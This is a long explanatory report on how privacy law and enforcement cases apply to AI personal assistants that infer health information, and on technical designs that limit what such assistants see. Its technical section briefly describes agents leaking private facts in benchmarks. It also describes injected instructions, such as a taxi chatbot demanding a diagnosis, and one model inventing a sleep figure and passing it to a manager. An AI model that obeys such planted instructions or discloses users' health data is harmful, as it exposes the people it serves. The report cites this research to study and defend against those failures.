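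The assistant may also come across a warning sign without looking for it. Suppose Ana types, "I'm shaking and feverish, can you move Tuesday's appointment?" She can still consent, so the vital-interests exception doesn't apply. Yet an assistant that moved the appointment and ignored the fever would be dangerous to someone who might be having chemotherapy. It can suggest that she call the clinic immediately and ask whether she wants help doing so. It can do this without telling anyone else, searching her logs or saving anything. If the provider had obtained her explicit consent to process health information in her requests, that consent would clearly cover this reply.

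### Other people in the home

The assistant can infer health information about people who have never used it. Ana's camera might record a pregnancy test on a shelf while the assistant is helping her find her keys. If she lives with one other woman, the inference "someone in the household may be pregnant" concerns two identifiable people, and her housemate has not agreed to any use of her data.

In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that the same information can be personal data about several people. "Ana or her father is having chemotherapy" is more likely to be true than "Ana is having chemotherapy", but it concerns two people's health. A provider that hedges this way to avoid a mistake about Ana may therefore owe duties to her father as well.

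Ana's father would have trouble using his rights. IAPP asks how a company could notify someone who has never given it any information, or honour that person's request. Article 14 waives the duty to notify when notice would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. If he asked for a copy of his data, the provider would have to confirm that he was the "Dad" in Ana's calendar, perhaps by collecting more information about him, and avoid showing him Ana's own records. He might also want the note deleted even though Ana still needed a reminder to drive him.

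Minimisation avoids much of this conflict. The reminder needs only "Drive Dad, Tuesday 13:15", so the assistant has no reason to infer or record his illness. A sensible default would be to save no health inferences about anyone except the account holder, and none about the account holder without explicit consent. If Ana needs the assistant to track the medicines she manages for her father, he can consent himself if he is able to.

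Visitors' protection is less certain. Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss self-driving cars, whose cameras record pedestrians they usually can't identify, so those people may have no rights over the data. A home is different because the same few people keep returning. The camera can single out the man who comes to Ana's kitchen every evening without knowing his name. If the assistant noted that his hands had begun to shake, it could be recording health data about someone who doesn't know the data exists.

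## How regulators and courts have enforced these duties

Most enforcement so far has targeted companies that sold location data or passed revealing details to advertisers. Far fewer cases concern what a company did with data inside its own systems, which is where Ana's assistant would draw its conclusions. Even so, several of the orders require specific tasks to carry out minimisation and purpose limitation, such as keeping a list of clinics or publishing a deletion schedule.

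### The FTC and visits to clinics

The FTC has no general data minimisation law to enforce, so it has relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

In January 2024 the agency announced settlements with two companies that collected phone locations through software inside apps. It alleged that one of them, X-Mode, had sold raw location data without removing visits to sensitive places. X-Mode had also agreed to supply a clinical research company with data on people who had visited certain medical offices, pharmacies or infusion centres around Columbus, Ohio. Ana's fortnightly visits could have put her on a list like that. The settlement barred X-Mode from selling data about sensitive places. X-Mode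 also had to delete the location data it already held, and any products built from that data, unless it obtained consent or made the data non-sensitive.

The other company, InMarket, ran a rewards app and a shopping-list app. According to the FTC, both asked for users' location to provide app features without explaining that InMarket would also use it for targeted advertising. InMarket kept the data for five years, which the FTC alleged was unfair in itself. In EU terms, the advertising was an undisclosed secondary use, and the five-year retention breached storage limitation. The settlement barred InMarket from selling or licensing precise location data.

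Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, fought its case for longer. The FTC sued it in August 2022, alleging that it sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, which buyers could use to trace people to health facilities and places of worship. A judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023, partly because the data revealed private facts only by inference and such inferences are often unreliable. An inference about Ana could also be wrong, because she may be driving her father. The FTC added more detail about how Kochava's data could identify people, and the judge let the amended complaint proceed in 2024. Kochava also objected that the agency had never defined "sensitive", according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Bars Kochava From Selling Sensitive Data Without Consent*.

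The two sides announced a settlement in May 2026. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) described it for KFF Health News in October. The article begins with Chris McQueen, a leukaemia patient whose phone showed advertisements for juice cleanses and "natural" cancer treatments during visits to the oncologist. It doesn't establish that location data triggered those advertisements, and McQueen's online searches could also have triggered them.

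### What the Kochava order requires

The judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) against Kochava on 25 June. The order lasts ten years and imposes no fine. Kochava neither admits nor denies the allegations. Some duties apply to the subsidiary that took over the brokerage business, and apply to Kochava itself only if it trades in location data again.

| Term of the order | Equivalent step for Ana's provider |
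|---|---|
| Keep a list of sensitive places and check it at least every three months | Keep an up-to-date list of clinics so that the phone can discard visits to them |
| Start removing sensitive location data within 2 days of finding that consent is missing, and normally finish within 30 days | Remove clinic visits logged before the user gave valid consent |
| Publish the purpose, business need and deletion period for each type of data | Publish a separate period for each of the four logs |
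| Check every year that people consented to the data suppliers provide | Check the consent behind data from connected apps |
| Disclose sensitive location data only with consent, to provide a service the person directly requested | Give a taxi company the clinic's address only when Ana asks for a taxi there |

The last term is the closest the order comes to purpose limitation. It applies only where the company has a direct relationship with the consumer, as an assistant always does but a broker usually does not. Consent must also follow a notice separate from the privacy policy, so a sentence in the assistant's terms of use would not be enough.

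The order's definition of precise location data covers GPS as well as positions inferred from Wi-Fi network names, access-point addresses or Bluetooth signals, so Ana's Wi-Fi log would qualify. The order's list of sensitive places includes shelters for survivors of domestic violence but not debt advisers.

Under a weaker provision, if a building contains both a sensitive place and an ordinary one, the company may associate the location data with the ordinary one only. This wouldn't apply to Ana's building, because its dentists and oncologists both run medical facilities. But if the clinic shared its address with a café, a broker could apparently sell her visits as trips to the café. Anyone who looked up the address could find the clinic, and a two-hour visit every second Tuesday would make them suspect that she wasn't going to the café.

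The order also restricts inferences drawn from location data less than the data themselves. Its ban on sales applies to precise location data associated with a sensitive place, so it may not cover a label such as "likely cancer patient" once the broker has separated the label from the location. Kochava must de-identify old location data or make them non-sensitive within 90 days unless it has proof of consent. Unlike X-Mode, it doesn't have to destroy products built from those data.

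The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement 2–0. The law firm Proskauer, in *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), reads it as a reminder that precise location data collected without adequate consent remain a priority for the agency. Individual settlements bind only the companies that sign them, though. The KFF article reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror cites a Stanford University study that found only 9% of data brokers were complying with a California law that lets people delete, correct and inspect their data.

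The Federal Communications Commission has also pursued companies that collect location data from their own customers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the agency in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to that data, Karl Bode reported on Techdirt.

### General Motors and data kept after they were needed

California's settlement with General Motors (GM), announced on 8 May 2026, is closer to Ana's situation than any of the broker cases because GM collected the data itself to help its customers. Its OnStar service gives drivers directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash.

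GM sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers from 2020 to 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s* (2026). The brokers wanted to build driver ratings for insurers. GM's privacy policy said it did not sell driving or location data.

In its complaint, the state treated the sale and the storage of the data as separate breaches. DLA Piper's *California’s GM Settlement* (2026) explains that selling OnStar data to help insurers set premiums violated purpose limitation. Keeping driving and location data long after OnStar had used them violated data minimisation, a rule the California Department of Justice had never enforced before. State law bars insurers from setting rates with driving data, so the sale hadn't raised Californians' premiums,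 but the state still brought the case.

GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, subject to court approval; it reportedly earned roughly $20 million from the sales nationwide. It must stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, ask the two brokers to delete what they bought, and delete the driving data it has kept within 180 days unless customers expressly consent. The FTC had finalised a separate order against GM and OnStar in January (CyberInsider, *California hits GM with record $12.75M fine for selling driver location data*).

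California's reasoning about storage would still apply if Ana's provider kept her GPS log for years after she arrived at her appointments but never sold it. It is unclear whether the state would have pursued GM over its old data if GM had never shared it, and the settlement lets the company keep data for some limited internal uses.

### Health details sent to advertisers

In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, which sells medical consultations and prescription drugs online. The agency alleges that the company illegally shared patients' health data with advertising platforms and misled customers. It also alleges that the company made subscriptions hard to cancel and charged people for medicines before they had consulted a provider. Hims & Hers called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

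Even a complete FTC victory against Hims & Hers would settle little about Ana's logs. People go to the company for treatment, so it clearly holds health data, and the case does not test data from which health information must be inferred. The case would matter more if Ana's provider shared the text of a medical question she had asked its assistant.

An earlier California settlement comes closer to the problem of inferring health conditions from other data. Healthline, a health information website, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.55 million after the state accused it of sharing article titles that suggested a reader had received a particular diagnosis. The state argued that this sharing breached purpose limitation.

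### *Maxwell v Amazon*

The first major private suit under Washington's My Health My Data Act concerns Amazon's advertising software, which app developers add to their products. Cassaundra Maxwell's complaint, filed on 10 February 2025, alleges that the software runs in the background and sends users' locations to Amazon. *Amazon SDK Consumer Data Collection Litigation*, a page by Maxwell's lawyers at Keller Rohrback, lists the Weather Channel and OfferUp among the apps. Someone who shares their location with a weather app to get a forecast may not know that Amazon receives it too.

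Maxwell claims that Amazon used the data for targeted advertising and sold them without the consent or authorisation the Act requires. Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025) explains that a breach of the Act counts automatically as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's consumer protection law, but the plaintiff must still prove an injury and show that the breach caused it. Maxwell argues that her data have a market value and that Amazon deprived her of that value. Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that the same federal court accepted a similar argument in a 2024 case against the retailer Costco.

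The complaint's link to health may be its weakest part. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington’s My Health My Data Privacy Law* that the complaint does not allege that Amazon connected locations to an individual or identified any medical facilities. Amazon denies collecting consumer health data, according to Trellis' *Federal Case Tests Washington State’s Health Data Privacy Law*.

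Amazon shouldn't escape liability merely because it never looked up the clinics, since Washington's location clause depends on what the data could reasonably indicate. But the data must include a relevant visit. Ana could point to 26 two-hour visits to one medical building. A plaintiff who can show only that an app recorded her location would need the court to treat almost any location history as health data.

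No ruling on the Washington claim has been reported. Law360's *In re Amazon Ads SDK Litigation* tracks a related case before Judge Barbara Rothstein and lists no news after May 2025. At that point, lawyers were still waiting for a court to interpret the Act for the first time.

### Grindr and Xandr

European regulators have gone further in treating a fact as sensitive when it reveals sensitive information without stating it. The clearest example comes from Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. It concerns sexual orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects alongside health.

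Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people, shared users' advertising identifiers, GPS locations and other details with advertising companies, along with an app ID showing that the data came from Grindr. In October 2025 a Norwegian appeal court upheld a fine of 65 million kroner, about €6.5 million. The court ruled that the app ID alone disclosed information about sexual orientation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*. It also found users' consent invalid because they couldn't use the app without agreeing to the sharing.

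Data that Grindr shared could pass well beyond its direct partners. PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations* describes one partner that had 160 partners of its own. One of those, AppNexus, reserved the right to share the data with 4,000 more.

On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian regulator fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million, for processing Grindr users' data in automated ad auctions. Microsoft had bought Xandr, formerly AppNexus, in 2022. Xandr had received at least the fact that a person was using Grindr, along with their advertising ID and IP address. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) reports that the regulator classed these as data concerning sexual orientation.

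The decision therefore relies on inference, because a person can open Grindr out of curiosity. The same reasoning would cover an assistant sold specifically to chemotherapy patients, because the app's name would reveal a great deal about a user's health. It would not cover the mere fact that Ana uses a general-purpose assistant. The revealing information would have to come from her clinic visits.

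Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent. The regulator replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, so it was a joint controller and had to verify the consent itself. If Ana's provider imported data about her from another app, it couldn't assume that the app had properly obtained her consent.

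The Norwegian regulator based its fine against Xandr on the lack of a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, not on data minimisation. Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million for allegedly misusing Grindr user*). On data minimisation, the French fine against the scooter company Cityscoot remains the more useful European precedent, although it was much smaller and did not concern health.

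### An assistant's own use of its logs

No regulator or court in Europe or the United States appears to have decided whether a general-purpose assistant may search its users' location, calendar or object logs for health information.

In the closest case, Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle allegations about Alexa, its voice assistant. It had allegedly kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete some transcripts and location data when users asked. Amazon denied breaking the law. The settlement bars it from using data covered by a deletion request to create or improve its products, which directly limits secondary use within one company. Much of the case was based on a federal law that protects children under 13 and restricts how long companies may keep their data. Ana is an adult, so she would have to rely on the parts of the case about misleading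 promises of deletion.

The other cases apply to Ana's data to varying degrees. A provider that sold records of her clinic visits would be in much the same position as Kochava or GM. One that used them for its own advertising would face the arguments against InMarket, which misled users about why it wanted their location. If the provider only kept the records in case they proved useful, GM would be the best American precedent. None of these cases closely matches a provider that added a note about chemotherapy to her account, although EU law and Washington's Act plainly cover the note.

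American settlements also have limited legal authority. Kochava, X-Mode, InMarket and GM all settled without a court ruling at trial that they had broken the law. Another company can study the terms to see what a regulator wants, but the terms don't bind it.

The way these investigations began may be one reason for the gap. The California investigation of GM followed newspaper reports that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. The Norwegian cases began when a consumer organisation hired a security company to test what data apps were sending out. Similar tests on Ana's phone could show that it sent her location to the provider, but not that the provider later inferred, on its servers, why she goes to the clinic.

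A regulator would need the provider's internal records to discover that, and it might have to wait a long time for them. The Norwegian regulator received the complaint against Xandr in January 2020, more than six and a half years before the fine. Xandr deleted documentation about its processing of Grindr users' data while it knew that the regulator was investigating, according to *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026).

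## Technical ways to limit what an assistant sees

Regulators find it hard to check what a provider does with logs on its own servers, so it is important to limit how much log data the assistant receives. Researchers have tried four main ways to do this: running the assistant on the user's device, filtering the data first, asking for permission task by task, and computing answers outside the AI model.

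### Exposure and leakage

Context exposure is the amount of personal data that a system gives an AI model, whether or not the model repeats any of it. Leakage happens when the model's output discloses something it shouldn't. If Ana's assistant reads five years of appointments to find the next one and then tells her only when to leave, it has leaked nothing, but the context exposure was large.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, measured how much sensitive information AI agents take in and how often they disclose it. They gave agents 389 tasks in working email, chat, calendar and other services filled with invented records. The tasks came with 1,175 sensitive facts that the agents should have protected. Across five models with no added safeguards, 79.2% of those facts entered the agent's context. In 46.8% of tasks, the agent's final action disclosed at least one of them. The two percentages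 can't be compared directly because the first is a share of facts and the second is a share of tasks.

Telling the agents to respect privacy lowered the leak rate only to 43.0%. The rate was much lower when a second model checked each outgoing message and could let a fact through, generalise it or block it. It fell to 19.7% when this model checked whether each fact was necessary for the task, which is close to the legal test for data minimisation, and to 17.8% when it checked whether the fact was appropriate for that recipient. The agents remained about as helpful as before, but 74.2% of the protected facts still entered their context, because the check comes after the agent has read the records. A provider could therefore truthfully report far fewer leaks while exposing almost as much data to the assistant.

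This study used three language models to identify leaks, and no person had checked the results. The agents also ran on models that companies have since replaced. In privacy tests by Kodathala and colleagues, three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each leaked in at most one of 20 runs, even when given the whole record.

Letting a model read more than the task needs can be risky even if the best models rarely leak and the user trusts the provider. The provider may store whatever the model reads, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email or calendar entry that tell the model to reveal the other data it can read. The unneeded access can also breach data minimisation, even without a leak.

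### Keeping the work on the device

If the model runs on Ana's phone, her logs need not go to the provider. Small models have made this more practical. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an agent that continuously watched people's computer screens and offered help. It used a model with 9 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, so the observations never went to an outside AI company. However, a phone has much less capacity than a powerful desktop computer with such a card. The paper also acknowledges that the agent personalises better the more it observes and retains, which increases the user's exposure.

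*PAAC* (2026) reports that device-based agents are still considerably worse than cloud agents at complex reasoning and planning, and proposes dividing the work between them. The phone replaces private details with placeholders, the cloud model plans with those, and the phone puts the real values back before acting. For Ana, the cloud might receive a request to get from PLACE_1 to PLACE_2 by 14:00. This works well for names and account numbers, but less well when planning depends on what kind of thing a placeholder stands for, since "CLINIC_1" hides the address but still reveals a medical visit.

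Some systems keep only part of the process on the device. *SensorPersona* (2026) describes software that infers stable traits from months of phone sensor data and stores the profile on the phone. While building the profile, the software can send anonymised data to cloud models. A provider could accurately advertise that it stores such profiles only on the phone, and many users would wrongly conclude that no data leaves it.

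*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that local processing determines only where computation happens. A local assistant can still combine a calendar with emails, save what it infers and later include that in a message. The paper assessed public documentation for two tools that let apps run models locally (Apple's Foundation Models and Android's AICore), Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and Microsoft Recall, which stores searchable snapshots of a computer's screen. All four scored 1 for data minimisation on a scale from 0 to 3. The documentation described broad limits on access but didn't show that the systems restricted their sources to what each task needed.

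Chung and Badhe work for Google, which makes one of the four products, and they didn't test any of them. A low score may therefore reflect thin documentation. Their warning about shared devices applies whatever the score, because local storage offers little protection from someone who can unlock the device. If Ana's partner knows her passcode, he could find out about the clinic by searching the history on her phone, even if the provider could never tell him about it.

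### Filtering the data first

A filter can remove data before the assistant starts work. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presents one for assistants that communicate with outsiders. Suppose Ana's assistant is booking a taxi and receives a message from the taxi company's chatbot claiming that new safety rules require every passenger's diagnosis. An ordinary assistant has her whole profile in its context and may disclose her diagnosis in response.

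AirGapAgent uses two models. The first reads Ana's request and her data, and selects the data the booking needs. The second communicates with the taxi company and has access only to that selection. Nothing from the taxi company reaches the first model, so a clever message can't cause it to release more. If the company has a good reason to request something else, the assistant must ask Ana.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with 20 invented people and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. With ordinary questions, an unprotected agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the information it should have kept private. When the questions included a manipulative story, it withheld only 45%. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases, but it supplied only 89% of the information that an ordinary task required, compared with 99% for the unprotected agent.

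The filter leaked some kinds of health information more than others. In a breakdown of a harder test, it never passed on medications or family medical history when it should have withheld them, but it passed on physical health in 18% of such cases and disabilities in 24%. The filter also depended on a precise request. When it received only the general area of a task, such as "health" or "schedule", average privacy protection fell from 97% to 69%. A broad instruction such as "look after me" would probably be hard to filter for.

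AirGapAgent reduces what the outward-facing model sees but not the total exposure, because the first model must read all of Ana's data to choose what to pass on. If both models run on the provider's servers, the provider still receives all of the data.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put the filter on the user's device. It handles the structured description of a screen that many agents read, in which every button and piece of text is a separate element. A small trained model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task:

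- If necessity is below 1, the filter removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, it replaces the content with a placeholder.
- Otherwise, it leaves the element unchanged.

On 662 test cases from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, the filter let through 10.1% of the sensitive, irrelevant content that the full screen would have disclosed. It kept 99% of the buttons and other controls that the tasks needed. Seven general language models that scored the same elements let through 19% to 31% of that content, and the largest did worst.

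Yu and colleagues measured which elements the filter kept, but didn't test whether agents could finish the tasks. The sensitive items they planted included passwords, login codes and notifications, which are easier to recognise than a choice of aisle seat that hints at pregnancy. The filter treats each screen separately, so it doesn't account for what an agent could infer over many steps, and it isn't designed to stop hidden instructions.

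### Permissions for each task

Ana could also decide what the assistant may use. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should by default use only the data needed for the user's task and need explicit permission for anything more. In October 2026 they compared this proposal with the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Users could opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising in 14 of the 29 products where this applied, and out of human review in only 6 of the 30. "Temporary" chats were often kept well beyond the conversation, for 24 hours on Perplexity, 72 hours on Gemini and 30 days on Claude.

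Kochar and colleagues read the companies' documentation but didn't check whether the settings worked. Their prototypes show that a working setting can do less than a user might assume. In one, a user searches for things like the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug. With the privacy preference on, the system still infers the user's health problems but doesn't save them. In another, an agent researches a product on several websites. Websites that honour the preference stop logging the visits, but the AI provider's log hardly changes.

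Permission requests also take effort to review. If Ana's assistant asks before every look at her calendar, she will soon approve requests without reading them. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) describes a model intended to reduce this burden. It predicts which permissions a person would grant, so that the person can approve a suitable group together. The predictions respect dependencies between permissions. For example, if the model predicts that Ana would let an agent place an order, it also predicts that she would grant access to the credit card the order requires.

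A prediction could help a provider decide which requests to show Ana first, but it couldn't replace her explicit consent to the use of health data. The provider would also be profiling her to guess how much privacy she wants.

### A broker that computes the answer

With a broker, the assistant never receives the log. It sends a question to separate software, which does the calculation and returns the answer. Kodathala and colleagues built AskWearables, a broker for data from watches and other wearable devices, and tested it in November 2026. It has three main parts:

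1. **A planner.** This language model reads the question and a list of available measurements, but never the stored data. It turns the question into a structured query, such as "total steps, last seven days".
2. **A gate.** This ordinary program checks the query against a permission that the user has given to one assistant for one purpose. It then chooses the coarsest answer that will do, from a yes or no, a comparison such as "below usual", a number, or the raw readings.
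3. **Fixed code.** If the gate allows the query, tested code calculates the answer. The assistant receives a short packet containing the result and any warnings about missing data.

The broker also writes a receipt for every release and refusal. The user sets the purpose in advance, so an assistant permitted only to handle scheduling can't get exact figures by claiming that its purpose is now sleep coaching.

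Kodathala and colleagues compared the broker with two common designs, one that gave the model the user's full 45-day record and one that gave it "open tools" that could fetch any data it requested. Nine models answered 100 questions about ten invented people, whose data contained realistic faults such as missing days or a phone and a watch counting the same steps.

| | Full record | Open tools | Broker |
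|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Typical amount of the record delivered per question (characters) | 11,630 | 666 | 934 |
| Privacy runs with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% (1 of 300) |

Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher with the broker than with the full record (95% interval 10 to 18). About half of this gain came from two sources that are weak evidence of the broker's quality. Some models ran out of space for their answer while working through the full record, and one question about trends used a scoring rule that matched the broker's own. Without those cases, the gain was about 7 points. Weaker models benefited most. Llama 3.3, for example, rose from 63% to 98%, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were already close to perfect with the full record.

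Exporting the full record gave the model 12.5 times as much data as the broker did. All 45 days were exported for every question, and a shorter export would have reduced that ratio. Open tools delivered less data than the broker because models usually retrieved one measurement over a short period. The broker's advantage over open tools is that it prevents the assistant from fetching data outside its permissions, even if someone tricks the assistant into trying.

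The leak rates also need careful interpretation, because in all four privacy scenarios the broker's settings withheld the information that would have counted as a leak. The broker design's only leak occurred when the model told a manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours", a figure it had invented. The test shows that the broker enforced its settings, but not that people would choose equally protective ones. Nearly all the leaks in the other two designs came from the six weaker models.

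The broker did worse on the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA) benchmark, a set of questions written by other researchers. It correctly answered 50% of the questions it should have been able to answer, compared with 56% for the full record, often because it disclosed too little. For questions about how many days something had happened, the gate released only a yes or no, although the code had calculated the number. The broker correctly declined 84% of questions outside its range, compared with 48% for the full record.

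After two rounds of changes, the broker matched the full record across six models, with both scoring 55% on new PHIA questions. Measured against PHIA's official answers, the broker still trailed the full record, 40% to 47%. Some of those answers are questionable because they count "the last seven days" as eight. But even when the scoring followed the questions' wording, the two strongest models did better with the full record.

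All three researchers work for Sports Vision AI, a company in this field, and they wrote both the broker and the scoring rules for the main test. They published their code and reported the unfavourable results, which makes the work easier to check. The data covered sleep, steps, heart rate and workouts, so the figures may not hold for GPS logs or calendars.

### Ana's reminder as a broker query

A departure reminder suits this design because its answer is a single time. Suppose Ana asks, "When should I leave for my next appointment?" A broker on her phone could handle the question in four steps:

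1. The planner reads her question and a list of permitted calculations, and selects "departure time for the next appointment".
2. The gate confirms that Ana allows this assistant to receive departure times.
3. Fixed code reads the hour and address from her calendar, gets her current position and looks up the journey. It subtracts 30 minutes for travel and 10 minutes as a margin from 14:00.
4. The assistant receives "leave at 13:20".

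The model never receives Dr Weiss's name, the clinic's address or Ana's position. If it had been given the full record, it might have received 43,200 GPS fixes from the past thirty days to produce the same answer.

The fixed code needs separate testing because it has to handle cancelled appointments, time zones and two entries at the same hour. An error would make Ana late even if the system kept her data private. The journey lookup is another weak point. If the phone gets the route from an online map service, the company running it learns where she is and where she is going. The phone can avoid this if it is able to calculate the route from a stored map.

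The broker also makes the assistant less flexible. If Ana asks whether she has time to buy flowers on the way, "leave at 13:20" isn't enough to answer, and the broker needs a new calculation and perhaps a new permission. Kodathala and colleagues deliberately kept their list of calculations short, which made 2,163 of PHIA's 4,000 questions unanswerable.

### What still leaks

Repeated answers can reveal a pattern that a single answer would not. After a year, an assistant that keeps every departure time would have 26 entries at 13:20 on alternate Tuesdays. These entries wouldn't show that Ana goes to an oncology clinic, but the assistant could identify a regular appointment and combine that with something she says in a chat. AskWearables can limit the number of answers per day, although its makers didn't test that feature. A daily limit wouldn't help here, because Ana's assistant needs only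 one answer a fortnight to build up this pattern.

A broker that answers more kinds of question would reveal more. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions can pick out one address among 1,024. A single coarse answer can also be revealing. Kodathala and colleagues point out that being told a temperature is unusual, even without the number, can hint at illness or a phase of the menstrual cycle.

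The timing of a query also reveals information. If the broker contacts the provider's servers only on days when Ana has an appointment, the provider can identify those days without reading any answers. The phone could avoid this by calculating the departure time and showing the alert itself. The language model would help Ana set up the reminder once and would never receive "leave at 13:20".

The broker cannot control an answer after the assistant receives it. The provider may keep it in a chat history or a saved memory, where it could outlast the calendar entry. Ana can also bypass the design through her own questions. If she types "When do I leave for chemo?", she reveals her treatment to the planner before the gate checks anything. A planner that runs on her phone would at least keep that sentence away from the provider.

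### Which legal duty each design helps with

| Design | Duty it helps the provider meet | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Data minimisation, by reducing the number of recipients | That the assistant read only what the task required |
| Filter before the assistant | Data minimisation for each task | That the filter chose correctly, or had a legal basis to read everything |
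| Permission for each task | Purpose limitation, and consent where the law requires it | That the user understood, or that the company obeyed the setting |
| Broker | Purpose limitation and data minimisation, and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard in a hospital | That collecting the log was necessary |
| Check on outgoing messages | Limits on disclosure, including HIPAA's | That the agent needed what it had already read |

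The law applies to the whole log, while most of these designs control only what reaches a model. A provider could use an excellent broker and still break the GDPR by collecting a GPS fix every minute, or 525,600 a year, or by keeping the fixes for too long. AskWearables holds each user's full record and relies on its operator to be trustworthy. For Ana's reminder, the broker would need only her current position and her next appointment, so the provider should combine it with a log that is automatically deleted when she arrives.

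A provider must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, and describing the design isn't enough. Chung and Badhe suggest tests with planted data. A tester could put a false oncology appointment in a calendar the assistant has no permission to read, then look for any trace of it in the assistant's answers. The tester could also delete an entry and check whether it remains in summaries, search indexes or saved inferences. Such tests can expose a failure, but a clean result covers only the places the tester looked and may no longer hold after a software update.

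The broker's receipts would give a regulator a more continuous record, since each one shows what an assistant asked for, under which permission, and what it received. They would also form a new log of Ana's appointments, so the provider would have to encrypt them and set a date to delete them. In AskWearables, each receipt includes a code calculated from the one before, which makes it possible to detect later changes by an outsider. The company that runs the broker could still rewrite the whole chain. Because Xandr deleted its records, a regulator would have good reason to want a copy of the chain's latest code kept where the provider can't change it, such as on Ana's phone.
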